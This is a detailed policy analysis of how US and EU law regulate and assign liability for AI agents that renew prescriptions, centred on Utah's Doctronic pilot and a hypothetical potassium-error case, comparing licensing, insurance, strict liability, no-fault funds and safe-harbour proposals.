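A regulator can require a safety check before any patient is hurt, whether or not an injury would have led to a legal claim. In the United States, the FDA oversees medical devices and the states license the people who practise medicine. An agent that renews prescriptions resembles both a device and a practitioner, and neither the FDA nor the states have taken full responsibility for overseeing it.

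### Which software the FDA treats as a device

Software is a medical device under US law if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information such as a patient's record, it must make its recommendations to a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption. It said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

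The developer in the potassium case could claim this exemption, because its agent reads records and a physician approves each order. The claim is weakest on the fourth condition, because a physician can't see much of the basis for the renewal if the screen leaves out the date of a blood test. The exemption depends largely on how the developer designs the software and intends people to use it, but the hospital decides how much time physicians have for review. An agent could therefore be exempt because its design lets a physician review its work, even if the hospital's physicians don't have time to do so.

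An agent that sends renewals straight to a pharmacy makes no recommendation to a professional, so the exemption should not apply. Executives at Doctronic, the company in Utah's prescription pilot, argue instead that the AI is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz said they try not to get "too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side". An FDA spokesperson said the agency had authorised no AI chatbots, and Perrone reports that the agency has signalled a hands-off approach.

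### Why agents are hard to authorise

The FDA has authorised the LumineticsCore eye test, which works without a physician's review, so autonomy alone does not prevent authorisation. But that test performs one task, whereas an agent that renews 190 drugs has to account for 17,955 possible drug pairs, as well as each patient's illnesses and any gaps in the record. A trial of ordinary size could not cover all of these combinations.

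Changes made after release are also hard to regulate. A maker normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022, it has also been able to get planned changes approved in advance by describing each change, how it will test the result and what result would be acceptable. This works well for a scan reader that its maker retrains on more scans, but less well for an agent built on another company's language model, because a new version of that model may behave differently in ways the agent's maker did not foresee.

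In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Agentic AI may take humans out of the loop* (2026), Reed Smith lawyer James Hennessy warns that an agent approved in January might work quite differently by July. Many agents do not refine themselves without human help, though the article assumes they do. The FDA could require developers to keep the model fixed and retest each new version. This requirement would delay repairs and would not catch changes at the hospital, such as a laboratory feed that stops working.

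When the FDA consulted on devices that use generative AI in 2026, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that would protect patients and still support innovation. Hospitals and manufacturers differ mainly over who should monitor devices after they are sold. They already disagreed in September 2025, when the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. The American Hospital Association wanted vendors to do more of the monitoring, because hospitals often cannot see how a model works and small or rural ones have few people to test it. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has argued that the FDA's existing framework is flexible enough for AI.

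Only the developer can repair a model, as hospitals argue, but the developer often cannot see what happens to patients. In the potassium case, the developer would have needed the hospital's help to discover that results from an outside laboratory were missing. If a rule had made either of them monitor the agent alone, the fault would probably have gone unnoticed.

### What Utah waived for Doctronic

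In a regulatory sandbox, a government waives certain rules for a supervised trial. Utah's legislature created one for AI in 2024. State officials signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and the company's service opened to patients in January 2026.

The agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, waives three sets of rules. The state will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. The company does not have to keep and supply the patient records required of other telehealth providers. The state will also not discipline clinicians who rely on the AI without dealing with the patient, if their only role is to be the named prescriber on a renewal. This last waiver reverses Elish's moral crumple zone, because the doctor named on the prescription has made no decision about it and cannot lose a licence over it.

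To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records. It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system, or refers the case to a physician. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point. The charge is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore.

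The list of about 190 drugs leaves out controlled substances and injections. The state says it also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list attached to the agreement includes lisinopril, one of the two drugs in the potassium case. It also includes a combination pill containing triamterene, a diuretic that, like spironolactone, makes the body retain potassium. An error like the one in the potassium case could therefore happen without breaking the pilot's rules. The AI is supposed to ask patients whether they have had the right blood tests, but patients may not know.

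*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) quotes researchers in *JAMA Internal Medicine* who found nothing in public documents to show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They wrote that rules cannot escalate a case based on data the system does not have.

### From full review to spot checks

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement in three stages.

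| Stage | Patients | Physician's review | Level on Liu and Liu's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | A2 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | A3 |
| Three | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% | A3 |

Later accounts describe the stages differently. Dinsmore says physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which would help explain why stage one has lasted so long. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company will check only 10% of cases in stage two, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement requires.

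Even the stricter version could miss uncommon errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or 240 in every 100,000. Reviewers in stage three would be slow to find these errors. If the AI made 1,000 renewals a month and one was dangerous, a reviewer checking a 10% sample would take ten months on average to find the first.

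### The medical board's request to stop

A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot, according to Perrone. The state's medical licensing board, most of whose members are doctors, learned of the pilot only after it had started. Its chair, Alan Smith, said the members were essentially told "you don't have a say in it".

Eleven of the board's 14 members asked for an immediate suspension. They argued that each refill is a new clinical decision, because a patient may have developed side effects or started another drug, and that refills issued without review can keep people on the wrong treatment for years. Perrone dates their letter to March, but the copy the state published is dated 20 April (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

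The next day, the state refused the board members' demand for an immediate halt. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still checking every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also complained that the members had acted outside a public meeting. The physician's checks were a good reason to refuse an immediate halt, but they did not address the objection to stage two, when renewals will reach the pharmacy before anybody has checked them.

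The doctors did get some changes. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and having the AI ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. It also proposed requiring a recent blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, another diuretic, but not for those on lisinopril. The office told Doctronic to remove from its terms the statement that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

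The office decided not to require access to health records. It said that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude people the service might help most. Doctronic must instead encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video consultation, and ask those who refuse why. The office concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most for long-term illness, the pilot's main focus. Doctors outside the state remained uneasy, and in June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards.

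The company argues that the service is needed because people fall ill when they run out of medicine. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed drugs causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. Those figures are national, and the pilot has not shown how many of these lapses it prevents. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page about the pilot's first three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said the state had no robust evidence of benefit yet. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately.

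### What the pilot has found so far

During the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. Physicians considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more, which would save physicians' time but might let more bad renewals through.

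Doctronic often cites a higher figure, 97%, which counts a renewal as correct if either of two physicians accepted it. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. Both physicians objected to the remaining 3%. If each physician independently objected to 9% of cases, both would object to the same case less than 1% of the time. The higher actual rate of 3% suggests that something was wrong with particular renewals.

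Agreement between the AI and physicians is also a poor way to detect missing information. The physicians, who worked for Doctronic, judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never saw a high potassium result, the physician would probably not see it either, and the two would agree.

The service received 2,317 requests from January to September and the AI completed fewer than 600, according to company data that Nonalgorithmic cites. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's figures.

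Utah set a clearer standard for its second pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's contract with the state listed what the company would measure but set no passing score. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both have fallen short of Legion's standard, although the two pilots cover different drugs and may count agreement differently.

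Doctronic was still in stage one in August, when Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had formed a joint working group with the medical board. The agreement's original 12 months ended in October 2026, but it allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic described the service as open in November, so the state has probably granted the extension. Utah has meanwhile expanded the scheme. In *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, Stevens (2026) reports new pilots in acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. In *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, Bruce (2026) lists four companies and says that Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health have signed on. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 more proposals.

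Stanford professor Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a cautious first approval leads to wider uses that get less scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable diabetes drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Review by outside evaluators is an improvement on review by the company's own physicians, but the evaluators will have more products to check before anyone has finished checking the first.

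### Europe's rules, and when they start

The EU AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment under EU device law. Software that informs treatment decisions usually needs this assessment, so an agent that renews prescriptions would normally be high-risk.

The developer must identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life. It must also use suitable training data and explain the system's limits to the hospital. If an agent renews prescriptions, its developer would find it hard to defend not listing the risk that the agent relies on old blood tests.

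The Act requires systems to be designed for human oversight. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it, and the Act specifically mentions automation bias. It does not require a person to approve every action, so an agent at A3 could comply. The hospital, as deployer, must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include time, in which case a hospital that allowed nine seconds per renewal would be in breach. The hospital must also monitor the system and, if it appears dangerous, suspend it and tell the developer.

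Like the logging duties described earlier, these duties will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. They will apply to software that sorts emergency patients by urgency from December 2027, because it is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. A system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This gives developers a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements.

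The requirements for devices could still weaken. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying them to medical devices only through future rules under device law, instead of directly. Manufacturers had complained about complying with two overlapping systems. Until 2028, patients depend on the existing device law, which requires evidence of safety and an independent assessment for most software of this kind. However, that law was not written with agents in mind.

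### Licensing an agent like a doctor

Some researchers think an agent that does a clinician's work should earn a licence, as clinicians do. Bressman (2026) criticises Utah's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*. TechTarget reports that he wants common standards for deciding when an AI system is ready to practise, and Perrone quotes him complaining that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

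Utah's slides outline how licensing might work. The FDA would evaluate the agent's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency" of supervised practice, and the licensing division would then supervise the agent as it does doctors. The licence could limit the agent to certain drugs or patients, and the state could revoke it. The pilot already has a drug list, supervised practice and a way to end the arrangement, but it lacks an independent examination before the agent is used with patients.

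Perrone reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have also proposed bills to license AI medical services, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would let an AI system prescribe if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system. Requiring both would stop a company from avoiding oversight by telling the FDA that it practises medicine and telling a medical board that it only sells software.

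Many doctors oppose licences for AI. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in March called for model laws to keep AI from replacing physicians in prescribing and to prevent independent licences for AI "providers". Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute attributes the resistance mainly to fears about income and jobs. Both doctors and the companies have money at stake, but that doesn't determine whether it is safe to renew a blood thinner without an examination.

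A more serious objection is that a licence assumes its holder remains the same individual, but a developer can replace an agent's model at any time. A state could license each version separately and require a new examination after any major change, though frequent updates would make that expensive.

Revoking a licence cannot punish software the way it punishes a doctor, and a company might release a nearly identical product under another name. The penalties would have to fall on the company, for example by barring it from applying again. Suspending an agent could also leave a million patients without refills on the same day, whereas suspending one doctor disrupts the care of perhaps a few thousand. A regulator might therefore hesitate to suspend an agent, so a licensed agent would need a backup service of human prescribers from the start.

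The proposal still stands despite these objections, but they make an AI licence much more like an airline's permit than a doctor's licence. The company would hold it, and inspectors would keep checking the company's operations.

### Oversight inside the hospital

Until regulators decide, most supervision falls to hospitals. The American Medical Association released a governance framework for agents in October (Gleeson, 2026, *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions*). Hospitals can ignore it because a professional association cannot impose rules on them. The association's *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* describes a wider policy that asks developers and deployers to match their controls to how a system is used and the harm it could cause. Under that policy, an agent that orders drugs would get much closer supervision than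 one that books appointments.

Many hospitals leave these decisions to a committee. Cheney reports in HealthLeaders that the committee at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts includes clinicians, lawyers, ethicists, and staff responsible for technology, risk and health equity. Such a group can ask questions that a single department would miss, such as whether the agent receives results from an outside laboratory. But a committee that stops monitoring the agent after approving its purchase will not notice when those results stop arriving. Someone needs the authority to switch the agent off without waiting for the next committee meeting.

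Continuous monitoring is difficult when an agent handles many cases. A resolution submitted to the American Medical Association (2026) in April proposed meetings at least monthly to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. An agent that prepares 200 renewals each working day would generate about 4,000 cases a month, far more than a monthly meeting could review.

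Sampling is more realistic but takes longer to reveal a problem. Suppose a model update doubles that agent's error rate from 1% to 2%, and a pharmacist checks 20 renewals a day without missing an error. Over 30 days, the pharmacist would expect to find 12 errors instead of six. If the hospital set its alarm at 11 or more errors a month, it would have about a two-in-three chance of noticing the change that month, and a 4% chance of a false alarm in a month when nothing had changed. By the end of the 30 days, the agent would have prepared about 60 more wrong renewals than it would have without the update. A hospital can reduce that number by testing each update on old cases before it goes live, provided the developer announces updates in advance.

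Hospitals also need to learn about each other's errors. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI safety incidents confidentially to outside bodies that can look for patterns, but participation is voluntary. Some states require hospitals to report certain serious medication errors, which might include the potassium case, but a hospital may report the wrong drug without mentioning the agent that prepared the order.

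### After an error

What a regulator can do about an injury depends mostly on which set of rules covers the agent.

| Rules | Who must report | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | The maker, usually within 30 days of learning of a death or serious injury; the hospital, within 10 working days | A recall, which can be a software update; court action or fines in serious cases |
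| Utah's agreement | Doctronic, when it learns of a bad outcome or complaint | The state can demand a plan or end the agreement at any time, which restores the ordinary licensing rules; no fine in the agreement |
| EU device law, now | The maker, within 15 days of learning of a serious incident, or 10 for a death | A correction, recall or ban on sale; penalties set by each country |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Mostly the same reports as under device law | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
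| State medical boards | Usually a patient or colleague who complains | A reprimand, suspension or loss of licence for the physician, but nothing for the developer |

In the potassium case, US authorities would most likely take no action. If the developer had treated its agent as exempt decision support, no one would have to file a device report. The medical board could discipline the physician for approving the batch without reading it, but it has no power over the developer and usually none over the hospital's staffing.

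If the agent were an authorised device, the hospital would have to report the injury to the developer once staff realised the agent might have contributed to it. The developer would have to tell the FDA, and could then add the missing date check at every hospital with one update. Without these reporting duties, the hospital could switch off its own agent while other hospitals kept using identical copies.

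## Proposals for dividing liability differently

Liability law is supposed to compensate injured patients and give everyone involved a reason to prevent further injuries. These aims can conflict. A public fund could pay the patient in the potassium case within months without determining who was careless, but if every developer pays the same levy, a developer saves money by leaving out the date check. A rule that makes only careless parties pay gives them a reason to improve, but the patient gets nothing until somebody proves who was careless.

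In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For errors caused by old test results, that is probably the developer, who has to write the date check only once, whereas a physician would have to look at every renewal. For other errors it could be the physician, who might be better placed to notice that a patient looks confused or has lost weight.

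Some experts doubt that the law needs much change. In remarks reported by Medical Brief, Stanford's Michelle Mello said courts are well equipped to resolve the legal questions. Harvard's Glenn Cohen pointed to obstacles patients face, such as having to prove that a better design was possible when the developer holds the information.

### Protecting physicians

Proposals from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents physicians, would move some of the cost of errors from physicians to hospitals and developers. Its liability framework, published on 29 October 2026, assigns each duty to the party best placed to prevent the harm. The AMA argues that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when much of a tool's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the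 potassium case, the framework would probably hold the developer liable for the missing date check, and the hospital liable for the missing laboratory feed and the nine seconds per renewal.

According to Bettelheim, the association asked in November for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that result. One of the association's examples is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which a physician may have no way to verify. In 2023 the association had asked only that physicians' liability be limited and follow "current legal approaches", according to Medical Economics.

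There is a good case for giving physicians some protection from liability. A 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, described in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, called the physician's position "no-win" because physicians are expected to rely on opaque tools and still answer fully for the outcome. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, told TechNation that placing all the liability on the end user "seems misguided".

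But the phrase "as intended" could make the protection nearly worthless. If the developer's instructions require physicians to compare every renewal with the chart, the physician in the potassium case did not use the agent as intended. A developer could write instructions so demanding that no busy physician would qualify. The rule on required tools would help this physician more if the hospital had required the agent. A hospital might try to avoid that rule by calling the agent optional while setting a workload that nobody could manage without it.

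The patient could also recover less than the full loss. Suppose again that a jury attributes 40% of a $100,000 loss to the developer, 40% to the hospital and 20% to the physician. If each pays only its own share and the law protects the physician from liability, the patient collects $80,000. Legislators could prevent this by requiring the jury to divide all the fault between the hospital and the developer.

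State medical boards expect physicians to keep more of the responsibility. Law360 reports that guidance from the boards' national federation makes medical professionals responsible for the accuracy of their conclusions, whether or not they use AI. Even on an AMA panel in 2025, one speaker said physicians were "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*. The speaker also wanted the law to make developers disclose what their tools can do.

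Hospitals and device makers have mostly addressed regulation rather than liability. Hospitals want developers to do more of the monitoring, and are unlikely to welcome liability for hidden faults in products they require. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, a device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

### Compulsory insurance for developers

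The November policy would also require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. Large hospitals can already bargain for this, as NSO advises, so a legal requirement would mainly help small clinics and patients who deal with a company directly. In the potassium case, the requirement would matter most if the developer were bankrupt, because its insurer could still pay.

Even if developers had to carry insurance, a patient would still have to prove a defect or negligence. The size of the policy would also limit what patients receive. If a developer has $1 million of cover a year and the same fault injures one patient at each of 40 hospitals, an equal split gives each patient $25,000. A much higher legal minimum might leave only the largest companies able to sell clinical agents.

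### Making the companies answer together

Under common-enterprise liability, the law treats several companies as one for the purpose of paying the victim. David Vladeck, a law professor and former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, proposed it for autonomous machines in *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which deals mainly with driverless cars. He meant it for accidents in which nobody can establish which company's part failed. In 2019, Hannah Sullivan and Scott Schweikart discussed applying the idea to medical AI in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*.

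The patient in the potassium case could collect full damages from any one of the hospital, the developer or the supplier of the language model. Those three would then divide the cost among themselves. The patient would have to show that the agent's error caused the injury, but not whether the error began in the model, the software around it or the laboratory feed.

How the companies divide the bill can weaken the developer's incentive to prevent errors. Suppose a date check costs the developer $120,000 a year and prevents one $200,000 claim each year. A developer that pays the whole claim saves $80,000 by building the check. If it splits every claim equally with the hospital, it saves only $100,000 in claims and loses $20,000 by building the check. The hospital could contribute to the cost, but the two would have to agree on that in advance. Dividing the bill by fault restores the incentive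 but brings back the dispute over who was at fault, although the patient would not have to wait for that dispute to be resolved.

Utah has shown interest in shared liability, but its prescription pilot does not establish it, so a patient would still have to bring a claim against a particular party under ordinary law.

### Strict liability that rises with autonomy

Strict liability could also go beyond defective products and cover every injury that an agent's error causes, however careful the company was. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. Operators of other systems would have been liable only for fault. The European Commission did not adopt the plan. It proposed the milder AI Liability Directive instead, which it withdrew in 2025.

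A version based on Liu and Liu's scale could keep ordinary negligence for tools that only advise. Strict liability would apply from level A3 upward, where nobody approves the individual action and the patient can no longer attribute the harm to a physician's careless decision.

Strict liability gives even a careful developer a reason to make its agent safer. In the earlier insurance example, an agent handled 100,000 renewals a year, and three injuries costing $200,000 each remained after the developer added a date check. If no court would consider the developer negligent or the agent defective, the developer pays nothing for them. Under strict liability it pays $600,000, or $6 per renewal. It would then look for safeguards that no expert witness had proposed, and might stop renewing drugs for which the injuries cost more than the service earns.

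Strict liability would not apply in the potassium case, because the agent is nominally at A2. If the threshold is A3, hospitals and developers have a reason to keep an approval button that achieves very little, because it would let them avoid strict liability. A law could take into account how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they refuse approval, but lawyers would then argue about those facts.

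Strict liability can also discourage developers from offering useful agents. Suppose an agent keeps people supplied with their medicine, which prevents ten injuries a year, but its errors cause three. Patients are better off overall, but the developer has to pay for the three injuries and earns money for preventing the ten only if customers will pay more for the service.

The AI LEAD Act, a more modest proposal, is a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, as the EU directive does, and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that waive or unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Most of the other proposals are about bodily injury, but this bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational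 injury, so it might help a trainee whom a defective AI examiner wrongly failed.

### A fund that pays without asking who was at fault

The usual model is the US vaccine injury programme, which began taking claims in 1988. A tax on vaccines funds the programme, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine protects against. If a person develops an injury on an official list within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it. Specialist judges decide the claims, and people generally must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion.

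Søren Holm, Catherine Stanton and Benjamin Bartlett argued in 2021 that medical AI strengthens the case for no-fault compensation in health care because it makes fault harder to establish. A fund could pay the patient in the potassium case without deciding whether the physician, the hospital or the developer was to blame. In a hypothetical example where five injuries in every 100,000 renewals cost $200,000 each, the fund would need a levy of $10 per renewal, two and a half times what Doctronic charges patients. Nobody yet has the records to calculate the real figures.

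The list of injuries would be hard to write. Vaccines cause a small number of recognisable injuries, but an agent that renews 190 drugs could contribute to any harm those drugs can do. Correct prescriptions also have side effects, so the fund would have to decide whether the agent had made a mistake, which is close to the question it was meant to avoid. Some errors are simple enough to list. For example, one entry could be dangerously high potassium soon after a renewal that relied on a blood test more than a year old.

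The eligibility rules of existing schemes would exclude some patients. The vaccine programme generally requires an injury that lasts more than six months, a death, or a hospital stay with surgery. Under the same rule, a patient who recovered from high potassium after a few days in hospital would get nothing. New Zealand has a much broader no-fault scheme for treatment injuries, but it covers only treatment given by, or at the direction of, a registered health professional, so it might not cover treatment prescribed by an agent acting alone.

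A fund financed by a flat levy charges developers of safe and dangerous agents the same amount. It could charge developers more if their agents injure more people, but it would need enough claims to distinguish more dangerous agents from chance differences in injuries. Regulators could use the claims to find faults even before the fund had enough of them to set fair levies.

### Safe harbours for disclosure

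The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers a safe harbour, which is protection from liability for companies that meet certain conditions. It would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors made when a professional, such as a doctor, uses its product to serve a client. The developer would have to publish the model's main design information and instructions, and document its known limits and failures. It would have 30 days to update these documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

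The bill reflects a reasonable view of what each side knows. Unlike a developer, a doctor can examine the patient, and a doctor who knows a tool's weaknesses can compensate for them. The bill would also give developers a reason to publish information they now keep private, at a time when the federal rule on source attributes is about to lapse.

In the potassium case, though, the developer could escape liability by publishing a statement that the agent does not check the age of test results, leaving the physician and the hospital to pay. The statement would cost less than repairing the fault, and it would not help a physician who has nine seconds for each renewal. The bill therefore does almost the opposite of what the AMA wants. It also gives developers little protection when an agent sends prescriptions straight to a pharmacy, because no professional is using the product.

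Utah enacted a narrower version in 2025 for mental health chatbots. A supplier that writes and files a safety policy, and also follows it, has a defence in some cases about unlicensed or unprofessional practice.

### Treating software as an agent in law

In law, an agent acts on behalf of another, the principal, who often has to answer for the agent's wrongs. According to the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of agency law, a computer program cannot be an agent and is only an instrument of whoever uses it. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in 2024 that the law should nevertheless treat AI programs as risky agents without intentions. Courts would judge the software's actions by an objective standard of reasonable behaviour and hold the people or companies behind it responsible.

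One proposal would make a hospital liable for its AI agent's error whenever an employee who made the same error would have been careless. This would fill the gap that vicarious liability leaves when software replaces an employee. For example, a nurse who renewed two drugs based on an outdated potassium result would have been careless, so the hospital would pay if its agent did the same, whether or not a physician approved the renewal.

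The principal is harder to identify. The hospital gives the agent its tasks, but the developer controls how it behaves and can change it overnight. Making the hospital pay gives it a reason to connect the laboratory's feed, but the developer's reason to add a date check then depends on its contract with the hospital. A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would, subject to several conditions, make developers of certain advanced models strictly liable to people other than the user if the AI's conduct would have been negligent in a human. The patient in the potassium case could qualify because the hospital is the user, but a Doctronic customer, who uses the service directly, might not.

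Comparing software with a careful human also creates a problem when the software is safer overall. An agent might make half as many serious errors as nurses do, but some of them might be errors no nurse would make. The hospital would pay for each of those, which would compensate the patients but could make the safer option look more negligent in court.

### Making the AI itself liable

Legal personhood would let an AI system own money, hold insurance and be sued in its own name, much as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but by 2020 Parliament had rejected legal personality for AI. In 2018 Jason Chung and Amanda Zink proposed giving IBM's medical system Watson a legal status close to personhood, and compared its role to a medical student's.

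If the agent were a legal person, the patient in the potassium case would sue it, and it would pay from money or insurance its owners provided. If a court awarded $1 million and the agent had $250,000, the patient would not receive the other $750,000 unless the owners had to pay it. Owners who did not have to pay it would have a reason to give the agent as little as the law allowed. A developer might fear losing the agent's money, but a debt would not make the software more careful. Personhood could therefore provide a new version of the excuse that California banned in AB 316.

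American legislators have been moving against legal personhood for AI. Idaho banned it in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024, and an Ohio bill would declare AI systems non-sentient and keep responsibility with people and companies. AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* (2026) rules out licensing AI. Licensing is separate from personhood, since an agent could hold a restricted licence through its developer without being a legal person.

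### The bills and the proposals compared

Congress ends its current term in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

| Bill or law | Approach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Product liability for AI | Introduced in September 2025; lapses in January unless passed |
| RISE Act, US Senate | Safe harbour for disclosure | Introduced in June 2025; lapses in January unless passed |
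| Rhode Island Senate Bill 358 | Strict liability for developers | A committee held it for further study in 2025 |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | No personhood for AI | Introduced in 2025; lapses at the end of 2026 unless passed |
| Utah House Bill 452 | Defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots | Law since 2025 |
| Utah House Bill 249 | No personhood for AI | Law since 2024 |

The last table compares the proposals for cases in which the patient can prove an injury. "Best preventer" means whoever could have prevented the injury most cheaply.

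| Proposal | Is the patient paid? | Is the best preventer deterred? | What must the patient prove? | Does it work without a clinician? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for physicians, with liability for organisations that require a tool | Only if the hospital or developer is liable and can pay | Yes for hospitals and developers; less for physicians | Usually fault or a defect; for a required tool, that its error caused the injury | Partly; there is no physician to protect, and a patient may not count as having been required to use the tool |
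| Compulsory insurance for developers | More reliably, up to the policy's limit | Only if safer agents cost less to insure | The same as now | Yes, if the policy covers an agent acting alone |
| Common-enterprise liability | Yes, if any of the companies can pay | Weakly if they split the bill equally; better if they divide it by fault | That the agent's error caused the injury | Yes |
| Strict liability above a set level of autonomy | Yes, if the company is solvent or insured | Strongly, if the law picks the right company | That the error caused the injury and the agent was autonomous enough | Yes; this is its main use |
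| No-fault fund | Yes, if the injury qualifies | Not by a flat levy | A listed injury, or an error that caused harm | Yes, if the law does not require a clinician's involvement |
| Safe harbour for disclosure | Less often than now | No, if disclosing a fault is cheaper than repairing it | Negligence by the clinician or hospital, or that the developer does not qualify | No; the protection depends on a professional using the tool |
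| Agency law | Yes, by the principal | Yes, if the principal is the party that can fix the fault | That the same conduct by a person would have been negligent, and caused the injury | Yes |
| Legal personhood | Only up to the agent's money or insurance | Hardly, unless the owners must also pay | That the agent breached a duty and caused the injury | Yes |
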